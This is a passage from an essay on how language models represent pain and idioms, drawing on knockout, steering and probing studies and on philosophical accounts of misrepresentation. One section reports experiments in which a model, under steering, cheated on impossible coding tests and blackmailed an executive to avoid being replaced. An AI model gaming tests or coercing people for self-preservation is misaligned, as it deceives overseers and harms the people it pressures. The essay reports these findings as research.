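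In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) traced eight idioms through Gemma 2 2B. He compared "That was a piece of cake" with near copies such as "That was a slice of cake", and measured how closely the activation at the last word resembled the one for "That was easy". By layer 4, the cosine similarity was about 0.6 for the idiom and below about 0.45 for the copies. Information moved between the idiom's words mostly in layers 0 to 2, and nearly always at the last word.

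"A slice of cake" has almost the same literal meaning as "a piece of cake". If the model worked out the figurative meaning from the literal one, changing "piece" to "slice" should have made little difference. The size of the gap suggests that the figurative reading depends on the particular words. Gomes chose idioms that the model recognised and substitutes that would break them, so a gap was to be expected. But he would have found few such cases if the model worked out figurative meanings from literal ones.

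Some attention components helped process several idioms, but they linked the words of each idiom differently, and there was no general "idiom direction". In the component that Gomes examined most closely, "kicked" and "bucket" had a match score of 72, compared with only 14 for "kicked" and "sack". An average over many idioms could therefore hide differences in whether each idiom depends on its literal meaning.

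*Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022) found a similar pattern in translation models. When an idiom was used figuratively, the models linked its words more strongly to one another and less strongly to the rest of the sentence than when the same words were used literally. All three studies fit the idea that a model handles a familiar idiom as a unit.

### Why competition doesn't settle the question

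If the figurative reading of an idiom depended on the literal one, we would expect the two to strengthen and weaken together. Oh and colleagues found that weakening one tends to strengthen the other, which looks more like competition.

The measurements may exaggerate how much the literal and figurative readings compete. Probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever the figurative words lose must go to other words, and the literal ones are obvious candidates. The experiment on the direct path has a different weakness. The total probability of the literal words fell by as much as 0.25 and that of the figurative words rose by as much as 0.20, but the researchers had removed the literal reading by substituting activity from the paraphrase with "die". That activity would favour "old" and "sick" whether or not a literal reading had been suppressing them. Gomes looked for components that worked against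 the figurative reading and found few, with small effects.

The literal and figurative readings also compete when the context calls for the literal one. Oh and colleagues placed some idioms after a sentence that set up the literal reading, such as one about a vending machine that swallowed someone's coins. Knocking out a layer 1 component still lowered the figurative total by 0.33, so the model had retrieved the figurative reading anyway. Similarly, "After the crash he had a pain in the neck" may briefly activate the idiom, in which case removing the idiomatic route could affect literal sentences too.

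Even strong competition between the literal and idiomatic readings of a phrase would not show how a pain feature relates to them. The feature may be part of the literal reading alone, and fire on the idiom only because the early layers have not fully suppressed that reading. Its idiomatic firings would then depend entirely on the literal reading. Alternatively, the feature may be part of both readings.

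The method used by Oh and colleagues could test whether the pain feature's firing on idioms is a remnant of the literal reading or also serves the figurative one. Researchers would knock out the early components that retrieve the figurative reading and measure how often the feature fires on idioms. In the first case it should fire more often, perhaps on 75% of idioms instead of 60%, and in the second case less often. An increase would support Fodor's verdict that the feature misrepresents the brother.

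Pain idioms may also differ from the idioms in these studies. The literal meaning of "kick the bucket" has little to do with dying, whereas a sore neck and an irritating brother are both unpleasant, and a feature might fire on both for that reason. "My brother is a pain" also contains no fixed phrase for the early layers to assemble.

### Fixed idioms and new metaphors

Fixed idioms and new metaphors may give different results. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) discusses a psychological theory called the career of metaphor. According to this theory, people understand a new metaphor by working out how the two things it compares correspond, and a familiar one by placing its subject in a category.

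The knockout test should therefore treat idioms and new metaphors separately. If removing the literal route lowered the feature's firing rate from 60% to 55% on idioms but from 50% to 8% on new metaphors, only its response to the metaphors would depend on literal pain.

Models seem to handle metaphors in a more general way than idioms. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) left idioms out and asked models to label short sentences, such as "The politician is glass" and "The welcome is warm", as literal or metaphorical. They looked for a small set of directions where swapping the activity between two sentences would swap the labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions trained on eight kinds of adjective together, including temperature, taste and depth, worked better on every kind than directions trained on that kind alone. For adjectives of strength, the swap succeeded 97% of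 the time with the shared directions and 61% with those trained only on strength. The shared directions had more training examples, but when Li and colleagues equalised the numbers in Gemma 2 9B, they still did as well or better on six of the eight kinds.

A general marker of metaphor could produce the asymmetry that Fodor's theory requires. If a model represented "warm welcome" as warmth plus the marker, removing warmth would affect how it represents both warm coffee and warm welcomes, but removing the marker would affect only the welcomes. The experiment doesn't establish that models work this way, because the directions control an answer about whether a sentence is metaphorical, and a model could give that answer without using the marker to understand the sentence. "Warm welcome" is also an old metaphor.

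*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) notes that human annotators struggle to separate new metaphors from conventional ones, and a comparison that is new to an annotator may be common in a model's training text. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2025) adds that models may rely on stable associations between words when they process metaphors. A model might connect "migraine" with tiresome paperwork through such associations, without drawing on anything it represents about headaches.

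Researchers could avoid both difficulties by inventing a word. A prompt might define a "florn" as a stabbing pain behind the knee and end with "That spreadsheet was a florn." If the feature fires on that sentence, but not when the prompt defines a florn as a kind of soup, then its firing depends on the literal meaning. Researchers could also use the prompt to check the knockout method. If the method showed the firing on "florn" to be independent of the literal firing, its results for "a pain in the neck" would deserve little trust.

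### Whether a knockout breaks a law

A knockout breaks the law that pain makes the feature fire only if it stops the feature from firing on literal pain generally. If the feature stops firing on English sentences with the word "pain" but still fires on "douleur" and on a description of someone who has been on the bathroom floor since four, the law still holds.

A knockout can also have effects beyond breaking the law. If a component's output normally lies between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 gives the later layers a value they never received in training, rather than switching the component off. For this reason, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each knockout as a dose of a certain size, and considers how far replacement by zero or by an average can push a component outside its normal range. Oh and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own knockouts. A gentler method for the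 pain feature would insert the component's activity from a matched sentence with no pain in it, such as "My brother has a car in the garage".

Networks can also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knocked out one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact, another attention layer's effect increased and made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that this compensation is usually imperfect but sometimes complete or even excessive, which makes knockouts an unreliable measure of what a component contributes.

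Compensation could make dependent firings look independent. If every idiomatic firing in the intact model came through the literal route, but a backup took over when researchers removed that route, the firing rate on idioms would stay at 55%.

This case is awkward for Fodor's theory as well as for the experiment. He explains "only because" by what would happen if pains did not cause the firing. With a backup in place, the idioms rely on the literal route but would still activate the feature without it. Philosophers of causation know the problem from other examples, such as hospital lights that run on mains power but would stay on in a power cut because of a generator.

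Researchers can test what the intact model relies on by holding the components between the knockout and the feature at their original activity, so they can't compensate. This may understate the dependence, because it also blocks any indirect influence the literal route normally has through them. Researchers should let the other components adjust if they want to see what would happen if the law failed. Fodor's comparison of possible worlds supports using the second measurement, but the first seems closer to what we mean when we call one firing parasitic on another.

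### Training a model without literal pain

A knockout shows what the idiomatic firings depend on once training is over, but not whether the feature would have come to fire on idioms if the training text had contained no literal mentions of pain. Early in training, a model might process "a pain in the neck" with the components it uses for sore necks, and only later develop a separate route. The idiomatic firings would then have originated in the literal ones but no longer depend on them. Only the present dependence matters on Fodor's theory, while a teleosemanticist cares about the origin.

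An idiom is decomposable to the extent that its parts contribute to its figurative meaning. *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (2026) found that decomposability influenced a model's representations of idioms most strongly early in training, and that its influence then declined. This gives some reason to expect that the idiomatic firing's dependence on literal pain also declines during training. Repeating the knockout test on copies of a model saved during training would test this.

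The more drastic approach is to train two models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without literal pain. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) describes this method, known as filtered-corpus training or controlled rearing, as an established way to study how a model's input shapes what it learns. The filter would have to keep idioms like "this form is a pain" but delete both the sore knee and the knight's wound, since fiction also uses "pain" literally.

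Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) is the closest to this in subject matter. They removed medical content from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered individual tokens and used the context on both sides of each one, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly below normal on biology, and about normal on other subjects.

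In one version of the experiment, Rathi and Radford left the medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. In another, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker. Only the second method would work for pain, because a model that still received sentences about sore knees could learn from them when predicting the words that followed.

Their results also give reason to distrust a pain direction from such a model. A simple classifier identified medical tokens from the filtered models' activations nearly as well as from a normal model's, but a similar classifier did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered models distinguish tokens they were trained on from tokens they weren't, rather than medical tokens from all others. Likewise, a direction that separated pain sentences from controls in a pain-filtered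 model might mark only unfamiliar text.

Filtering may also leave a lot of indirect evidence behind. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models with and without the sentences that illustrate a rule of grammar or state a fact. One rule was that words such as "anymore" usually need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Without such examples, accuracy on this rule fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were much harder to remove. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both places, and often those that mentioned only one. Even so, accuracy on facts that the training text supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

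Pain is probably more like the facts, since a model could learn a good deal about it from text on limping, dentists and aspirin. If the filtered model still had a feature that responded to both idioms and descriptions of pain, this would not show that the response to idioms had never depended on literal pain.

A negative result would be hard to interpret too, because retraining is practical only for fairly small models. The small models in *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) learned some of the grammar of phrases with "let alone" but scored 4.9% on a test of their meaning, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1. A small model might fail to connect annoying brothers with pain however many descriptions of literal pain its training text contained.

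It is also unclear which features to compare across the two models. Fodor's condition concerns one state with two kinds of cause. A model trained without any text about literal pain might well have a feature that fires on "my brother is a pain", but that could simply be a nuisance feature, and it would not show that nuisances could activate the original model's *pain* feature if pain did not. Starting both models from the same initial weights, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, might make their features easier to match. But the amount of text on a subject can change how a model represents it. In a small artificial network, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that features with little training data overlapped more with others, and that the overlap fell sharply as the data increased. A model trained on almost no pain text might have no separate direction for pain. The knockout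 test avoids this problem because researchers measure the same feature before and after the damage.

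## What the rest of the network does with the firing

Knocking out components upstream of a pain feature shows what makes it fire, while knocking out the feature itself shows what its firing causes. Those effects can reveal whether the model has made a mistake.

Suppose a user complains that a neighbour is a pain in the neck, and the feature fires. If the later layers treat the complaint as a report of an injury and the model recommends a heat pack, the model has failed at its task, whatever label researchers gave the feature. But the firing alone causes no error if the later layers treat the complaint as being about a nuisance.

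Information can also be present in a network without affecting anything. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several sciences use the word "representation", considers a state in one brain area that cannot influence any other area. Such a state would play no part in producing behaviour, so calling it a representation would not help explain what the animal does. If a feature cleanly separates pain sentences from controls, that shows the model has the information, but not that the model uses it.

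### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this idea into a set of tests. She divides a model at some layer into an upstream part that produces activations and a downstream part that uses them. She also fixes a task, with a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property if they meet three criteria:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
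2. Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding offers these as building blocks that different theories of content can share, and does not claim that they settle what a state is about.

To test whether activations contain information about a property, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the property from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is there. To test whether the model uses the information, they alter an activation so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give roughly the same answers as before. If the model does use it, its output should get worse in a way that fits the missing information. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability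 of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, erasing that information should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" might also be a worse prediction, but it would not show that the model had been using that information.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers start with a case the model gets wrong, move the activation towards the correct value of the property, and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, altering the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

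*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a small network that compares items, such as two faces that may have the same expression. When the network misrepresents two items as the same, this helps explain why it outputs the wrong label.

### Two pains in the neck

The phrase "a pain in the neck" is literal in "I woke with a pain in the neck" and figurative in "My neighbour is a pain in the neck". The first sentence might continue "and could barely turn my head", and the second "and his dog barks all night". If a user sends either one to an assistant and asks what to do, the assistant should suggest heat and gentle movement for the sore neck, but earplugs or a polite conversation for the annoying neighbour. Responding to one complaint as if it were the other would be a mistake.

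Suppose a pain feature fires on both sentences. Researchers could remove its activity, or strengthen it by steering, and count how often the replies about the neighbour contain medical advice. The percentages below are invented.

| What is going on | Feature intact | Feature removed | Feature strongly boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firing causes the mistake | 30% | 3% | 70% |
| Something else causes the mistake | 30% | 29% | 33% |
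| The firing is harmless | 1% | 1% | 25% |

In the first case, the feature meets Harding's test for misrepresenting the neighbour as a pain, because correcting it improves the replies. In the second, the model has misunderstood the message, but the error is not in the feature. In the third, there is no error to correct.

Researchers should also remove the feature on the sentence about waking up. If the rate of medical advice there drops from 98% to 70%, the model normally uses the feature to recognise real pain. If it stays at 98%, the model may not be using the feature for advice. The removal should not affect unrelated abilities. If the model could no longer identify that the other message was about a neighbour, the intervention would have damaged more than the pain feature.

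As with the French loaf, a harmless result could hide an error that the model later corrected. Harding suggests checking an intervention against the predictions at each later layer, by converting that layer's activations directly into token probabilities. This could reveal an intermediate mistake even when the model's final answer was correct.

Harding also identifies a problem with the common method of copying in an activation from another sentence. Suppose researchers try to correct the pain feature with its activation from "My neighbour is a nuisance". This works only if the model represents that sentence correctly. If the feature fires there too, copying its activation corrects nothing, and the model's unchanged reply would wrongly suggest that the feature had no effect on it.

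### How an error spreads

Harding draws on the idea, developed in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), that correct representation explains a system's success at a task and misrepresentation explains its failure. Shea adds that one misrepresentation should lead to further errors downstream that make sense given its content. Suppose a visual system first works out the colour and motion of small patches, then combines them to judge how a whole surface is moving. A mistake about colour can cause a mistake about the surface, but not the reverse if information flows only forwards.

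If the pain feature misrepresents the neighbour, the model's mistakes should share a theme. Its output might include advice to use a heat pack, a question about when the pain began and a suggestion to see a doctor if an arm goes numb. The model should still represent the neighbour as a person who lives nearby, because that information has a different source. If removing the feature eliminated all the medical remarks, the content *pain* would explain the errors well. A merely disruptive signal would be more likely to produce unrelated errors.

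### Changing only the dose

No published experiment seems to have removed a pain feature while a model read an idiom. The evidence is better on how models use representations of emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the meaning of a situation or only to its wording. In one set of prompts, a user reported taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. Only the number of milligrams changed, from safe to dangerous, and the activations of the emotion directions changed with it.

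In a related prompt, the user is pain-free and feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, and wants help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses at the number itself. In later layers, the direction for "terrified" was more active for the larger dose, and the difference was pronounced just before the assistant's reply. The user expresses no fear, so the researchers interpret this activity as the model's assessment of the danger.

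Denials showed a similar progression. In the early layers, messages about feeling an emotion and messages about not feeling it produced similar activity at the emotion word. By the late layers, activity for the denied emotion had fallen almost to zero.

If pain features behave similarly, an early firing on "My neighbour is a pain in the neck" is weak evidence of a mistake, since later layers may still use the rest of the sentence. A late firing just before the reply would be more worrying.

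The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by steering. In one experiment, they gave it coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as steering along the "desperate" direction went from −0.1 to +0.1, where 0.1 is a tenth of the typical size of the activation. With the "calm" direction, it fell from about 65% to about 10%.

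In another experiment, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced. The assistant discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of trials. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and steering away from it at the same strength lowered the rate to 0%.

A representation may influence a continuation without this being apparent from the text. In one coding example, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat, but its text showed no clear sign of emotion. Likewise, a pain feature could change the advice a model gives about a neighbour without making it mention pain.

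### Pain, pleasure and points

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked more directly at how a model uses representations of pain. They asked the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B to choose 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points. In some prompts, choosing 3 would also bring a moment of pain, and in others, choosing 2 would bring a moment of pleasure. The prompts gave the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or in words such as "very mild". They collected 50 replies at each intensity.

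| Prompt | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for choosing 3, intensity as a number | 99.2% | 0% |
| Pain for choosing 3, intensity in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, intensity as a number | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, intensity in words | 0.25% | 99.25% |

The model gave up a point to avoid even the mildest pain. It gave up a point for pleasure when the prompt rated the pleasure with a number, but almost never when the prompt described it in words.

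Bianco and Shiller then trained probes on the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. At the last token of the prompt, the probes separated pain from pleasure perfectly (a score of 1.00) from the first or second layer onwards. A comparison classifier trained on counts of words and word pairs scored 0.259, so it usually ranked the prompts the wrong way round. Reversing its ranking gives 0.741, still well below the probes.

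This comparison is hard to interpret. In the published templates, every pain prompt contains the word "pain", and every pleasure prompt has "pleasure" in its place. Counting either word should therefore separate the prompts perfectly, so a score of 0.741 looks more like a weakness of the baseline than a limit on how well wording can separate them. The researchers also scored the probes on the same prompts used to train them. They acknowledge that wording could explain the early separation.

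Bianco and Shiller's interventions provide evidence about how the rest of the network uses a pain feature. A model gives every possible token a score before it produces probabilities. Bianco and Shiller measured the score for "2" minus the score for "3". They built a difference-of-means direction pointing from pain prompts to pleasure prompts and used it to intervene at the last token in layer 15. The final column below converts each average difference into the probability of choosing 2 when the only options are 2 and 3.

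| Intervention | Score for 2 minus score for 3 | Probability of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 78% |
| Push towards pleasure, strength 200 | 2.19 | 90% |
| Push towards pain, strength 200 | −0.31 | 42% |
| Remove activity along the direction | 1.125 | 75% |
| Replace the activation with the pain or pleasure average | 1.25 | 78% |

At strengths of 2 or less, steering had almost no effect. It worked best on the output of the attention components in layer 14, where the strongest pushes changed the score difference by +2.00 and −2.19. In layer 13 the effect reversed, so pushing towards pleasure weakened the model's preference for "2". To check the method, the researchers also steered at layer 15 with a direction constructed to favour "2" over "3". At a strength of 200, this raised the difference by almost 50, so a faulty procedure doesn't explain the small effects of the pain and pleasure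 direction.

The model plainly used something in the prompts, because its choices changed completely, but the evidence that it used this particular direction is much weaker. By Harding's standard, removing information the model relies on should make its output worse, but here the removal changed the probability of choosing 2 by only about two percentage points.

The design also makes it hard to predict what steering should do. Pain for choosing 3 and pleasure for choosing 2 are both reasons to choose 2, so a model could respond to either without using the difference between them. Steering a pain prompt towards pleasure might even make 3 more attractive, because choosing 3 would no longer bring pain. Attaching pain and pleasure to the same option in different prompts would give a clear prediction.

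### What interventions can miss or create

Strongly boosting a feature can create effects that its ordinary firing does not have. In the invented example of the harmless firing, removing the feature changed nothing, but a strong boost made a quarter of the replies medical. Those replies would show that the later layers *can* respond to the feature, but not that they normally do so on the neighbour sentence.

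Stronger steering can also change what the model does, not just how often it does it. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered towards "angry", blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with no leverage.

To avoid such effects, researchers could keep a feature within the range it reaches on ordinary text. If a pain feature typically reaches 2 on idioms and 5 on literal pain, raising it from 2 to 5 on the neighbour sentence is a reasonable test of what would happen if the feature responded to the idiom as it does to an injury, but raising it to 50 is not. Bianco and Shiller similarly recommend measuring steering strength in units of the natural variation in activations.

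Steering results are also more credible when they agree with what happens without intervention. Sofroniew and colleagues had their model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and gave each activity a chess-style rating based on how often the model preferred it. They then steered the model at the words describing half of the activities. Steering with the "blissful" direction raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotion directions, the effect of steering correlated strongly (0.85) with how well the direction's activity without steering had predicted the model's preferences. The steering was strong, at half the typical size of the activation, but this correlation makes it less likely that steering alone created the effect.

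Removing a feature avoids the problem of excessive strength, but it can miss a real use if other components carry the same information. Bianco and Shiller suggest this may explain their small result, since the relevant evidence is probably spread over several components. The 26 layers they did not analyse could also have compensated for the change. Unlike removing a feature, subtracting a fixed amount of a direction can push activity below its normal level. The fall in blackmail from 22% to 0% therefore doesn't measure how much ordinary "desperate" activity had contributed.

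### One firing, two consumers

Even a perfect intervention might give different answers for different parts of the model. In Shea's example, a firefly's flash signals to another firefly that a receptive female is nearby, but a predator can use the same flash to find a nutritious insect. Something similar happens inside an animal when the brain sends a movement command to the muscles and a copy to the sensory systems. The signal is an instruction for the muscles and a report of movement for the sensory systems.

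The teleosemantic account already allowed a pain feature to have different contents for different consumers. For example, in 100 messages containing the word "pain", half literal and half idiomatic, a feature might fire on all 50 literal ones and 30 of the idiomatic ones. One later component might recommend medical advice whenever the feature fires. Another might use the firing to predict words that commonly appear in phrases with "pain", such as "neck".

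Shea proposes a rough test for content. Researchers imagine making a state correlate more closely with one property or another, and ask which change would most improve performance. (Weakening the right correlation should also do the most harm.) In this example, with invented numbers, the test favours a different content for each component:

| Component | Correct now | If the feature fired only on pain | If it fired on all pain talk |
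|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends medical advice | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Predicts words from phrases with "pain" | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The 30 idiomatic firings are errors for the component that gives advice, where the feature's content is *pain*, but correct for the component that predicts words, where the content is *pain talk*.

Researchers could look for this in a real model by removing the feature's direction from the input to one later component at a time. If removing it from the first component's input stopped the model from mentioning heat packs, and removing it from the second component's input made "neck" less likely, the two components would be using the same firing in different ways.

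### Whether content is relative to a task

Critics can object that, on this approach, a feature has content only relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) raises this objection to Harding's criteria. If a state represents something only in relation to one task, a finding about that task supports fewer general conclusions about the model. The paper also leaves misrepresentation out of its own criteria, arguing that we can establish that a state is a representation without such a criterion. But we still need an account of error to tell whether the firing on the neighbour was a mistake.

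Harding accepts that her notion of representation is relative to a task. She specifies the task in advance because she wants to explain how models succeed and fail, and she thinks researchers need such explanations even if nothing inside a model has meaning independently of people. The drawback is that two researchers who specify different tasks can judge the same firing differently without either being mistaken.

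Shea's theory gives researchers less freedom. A task counts only if the system achieves its outcome reliably in varied circumstances, and if natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has helped to establish that outcome. For a language model, training would qualify as learning. A researcher could not give the pain feature a new content just by deciding to use the model to sort idioms. But a model trained to predict text and then to give advice may have learned both tasks, so the feature could still have two contents.

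Different uses don't always require different contents. Shea discusses a brain area whose activity tracks how many items someone has just seen or heard. The brain uses this activity differently for tones and for objects, but Shea argues that it represents number in both cases, rather than *number of tones* in one and *number of objects* in the other. On his account, a separate signal records what kind of thing the person is counting. This account explains more because people can also compare the number of tones with the number of objects.

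A pain feature may work in the same way, representing pain in both neck sentences while a separate signal records its status. Researchers could test this by copying the status signal from the neighbour sentence into the one about waking up, leaving the pain feature unchanged. If the model then gave advice about a nuisance instead of recommending a heat pack, the feature's content could be the same in both sentences.
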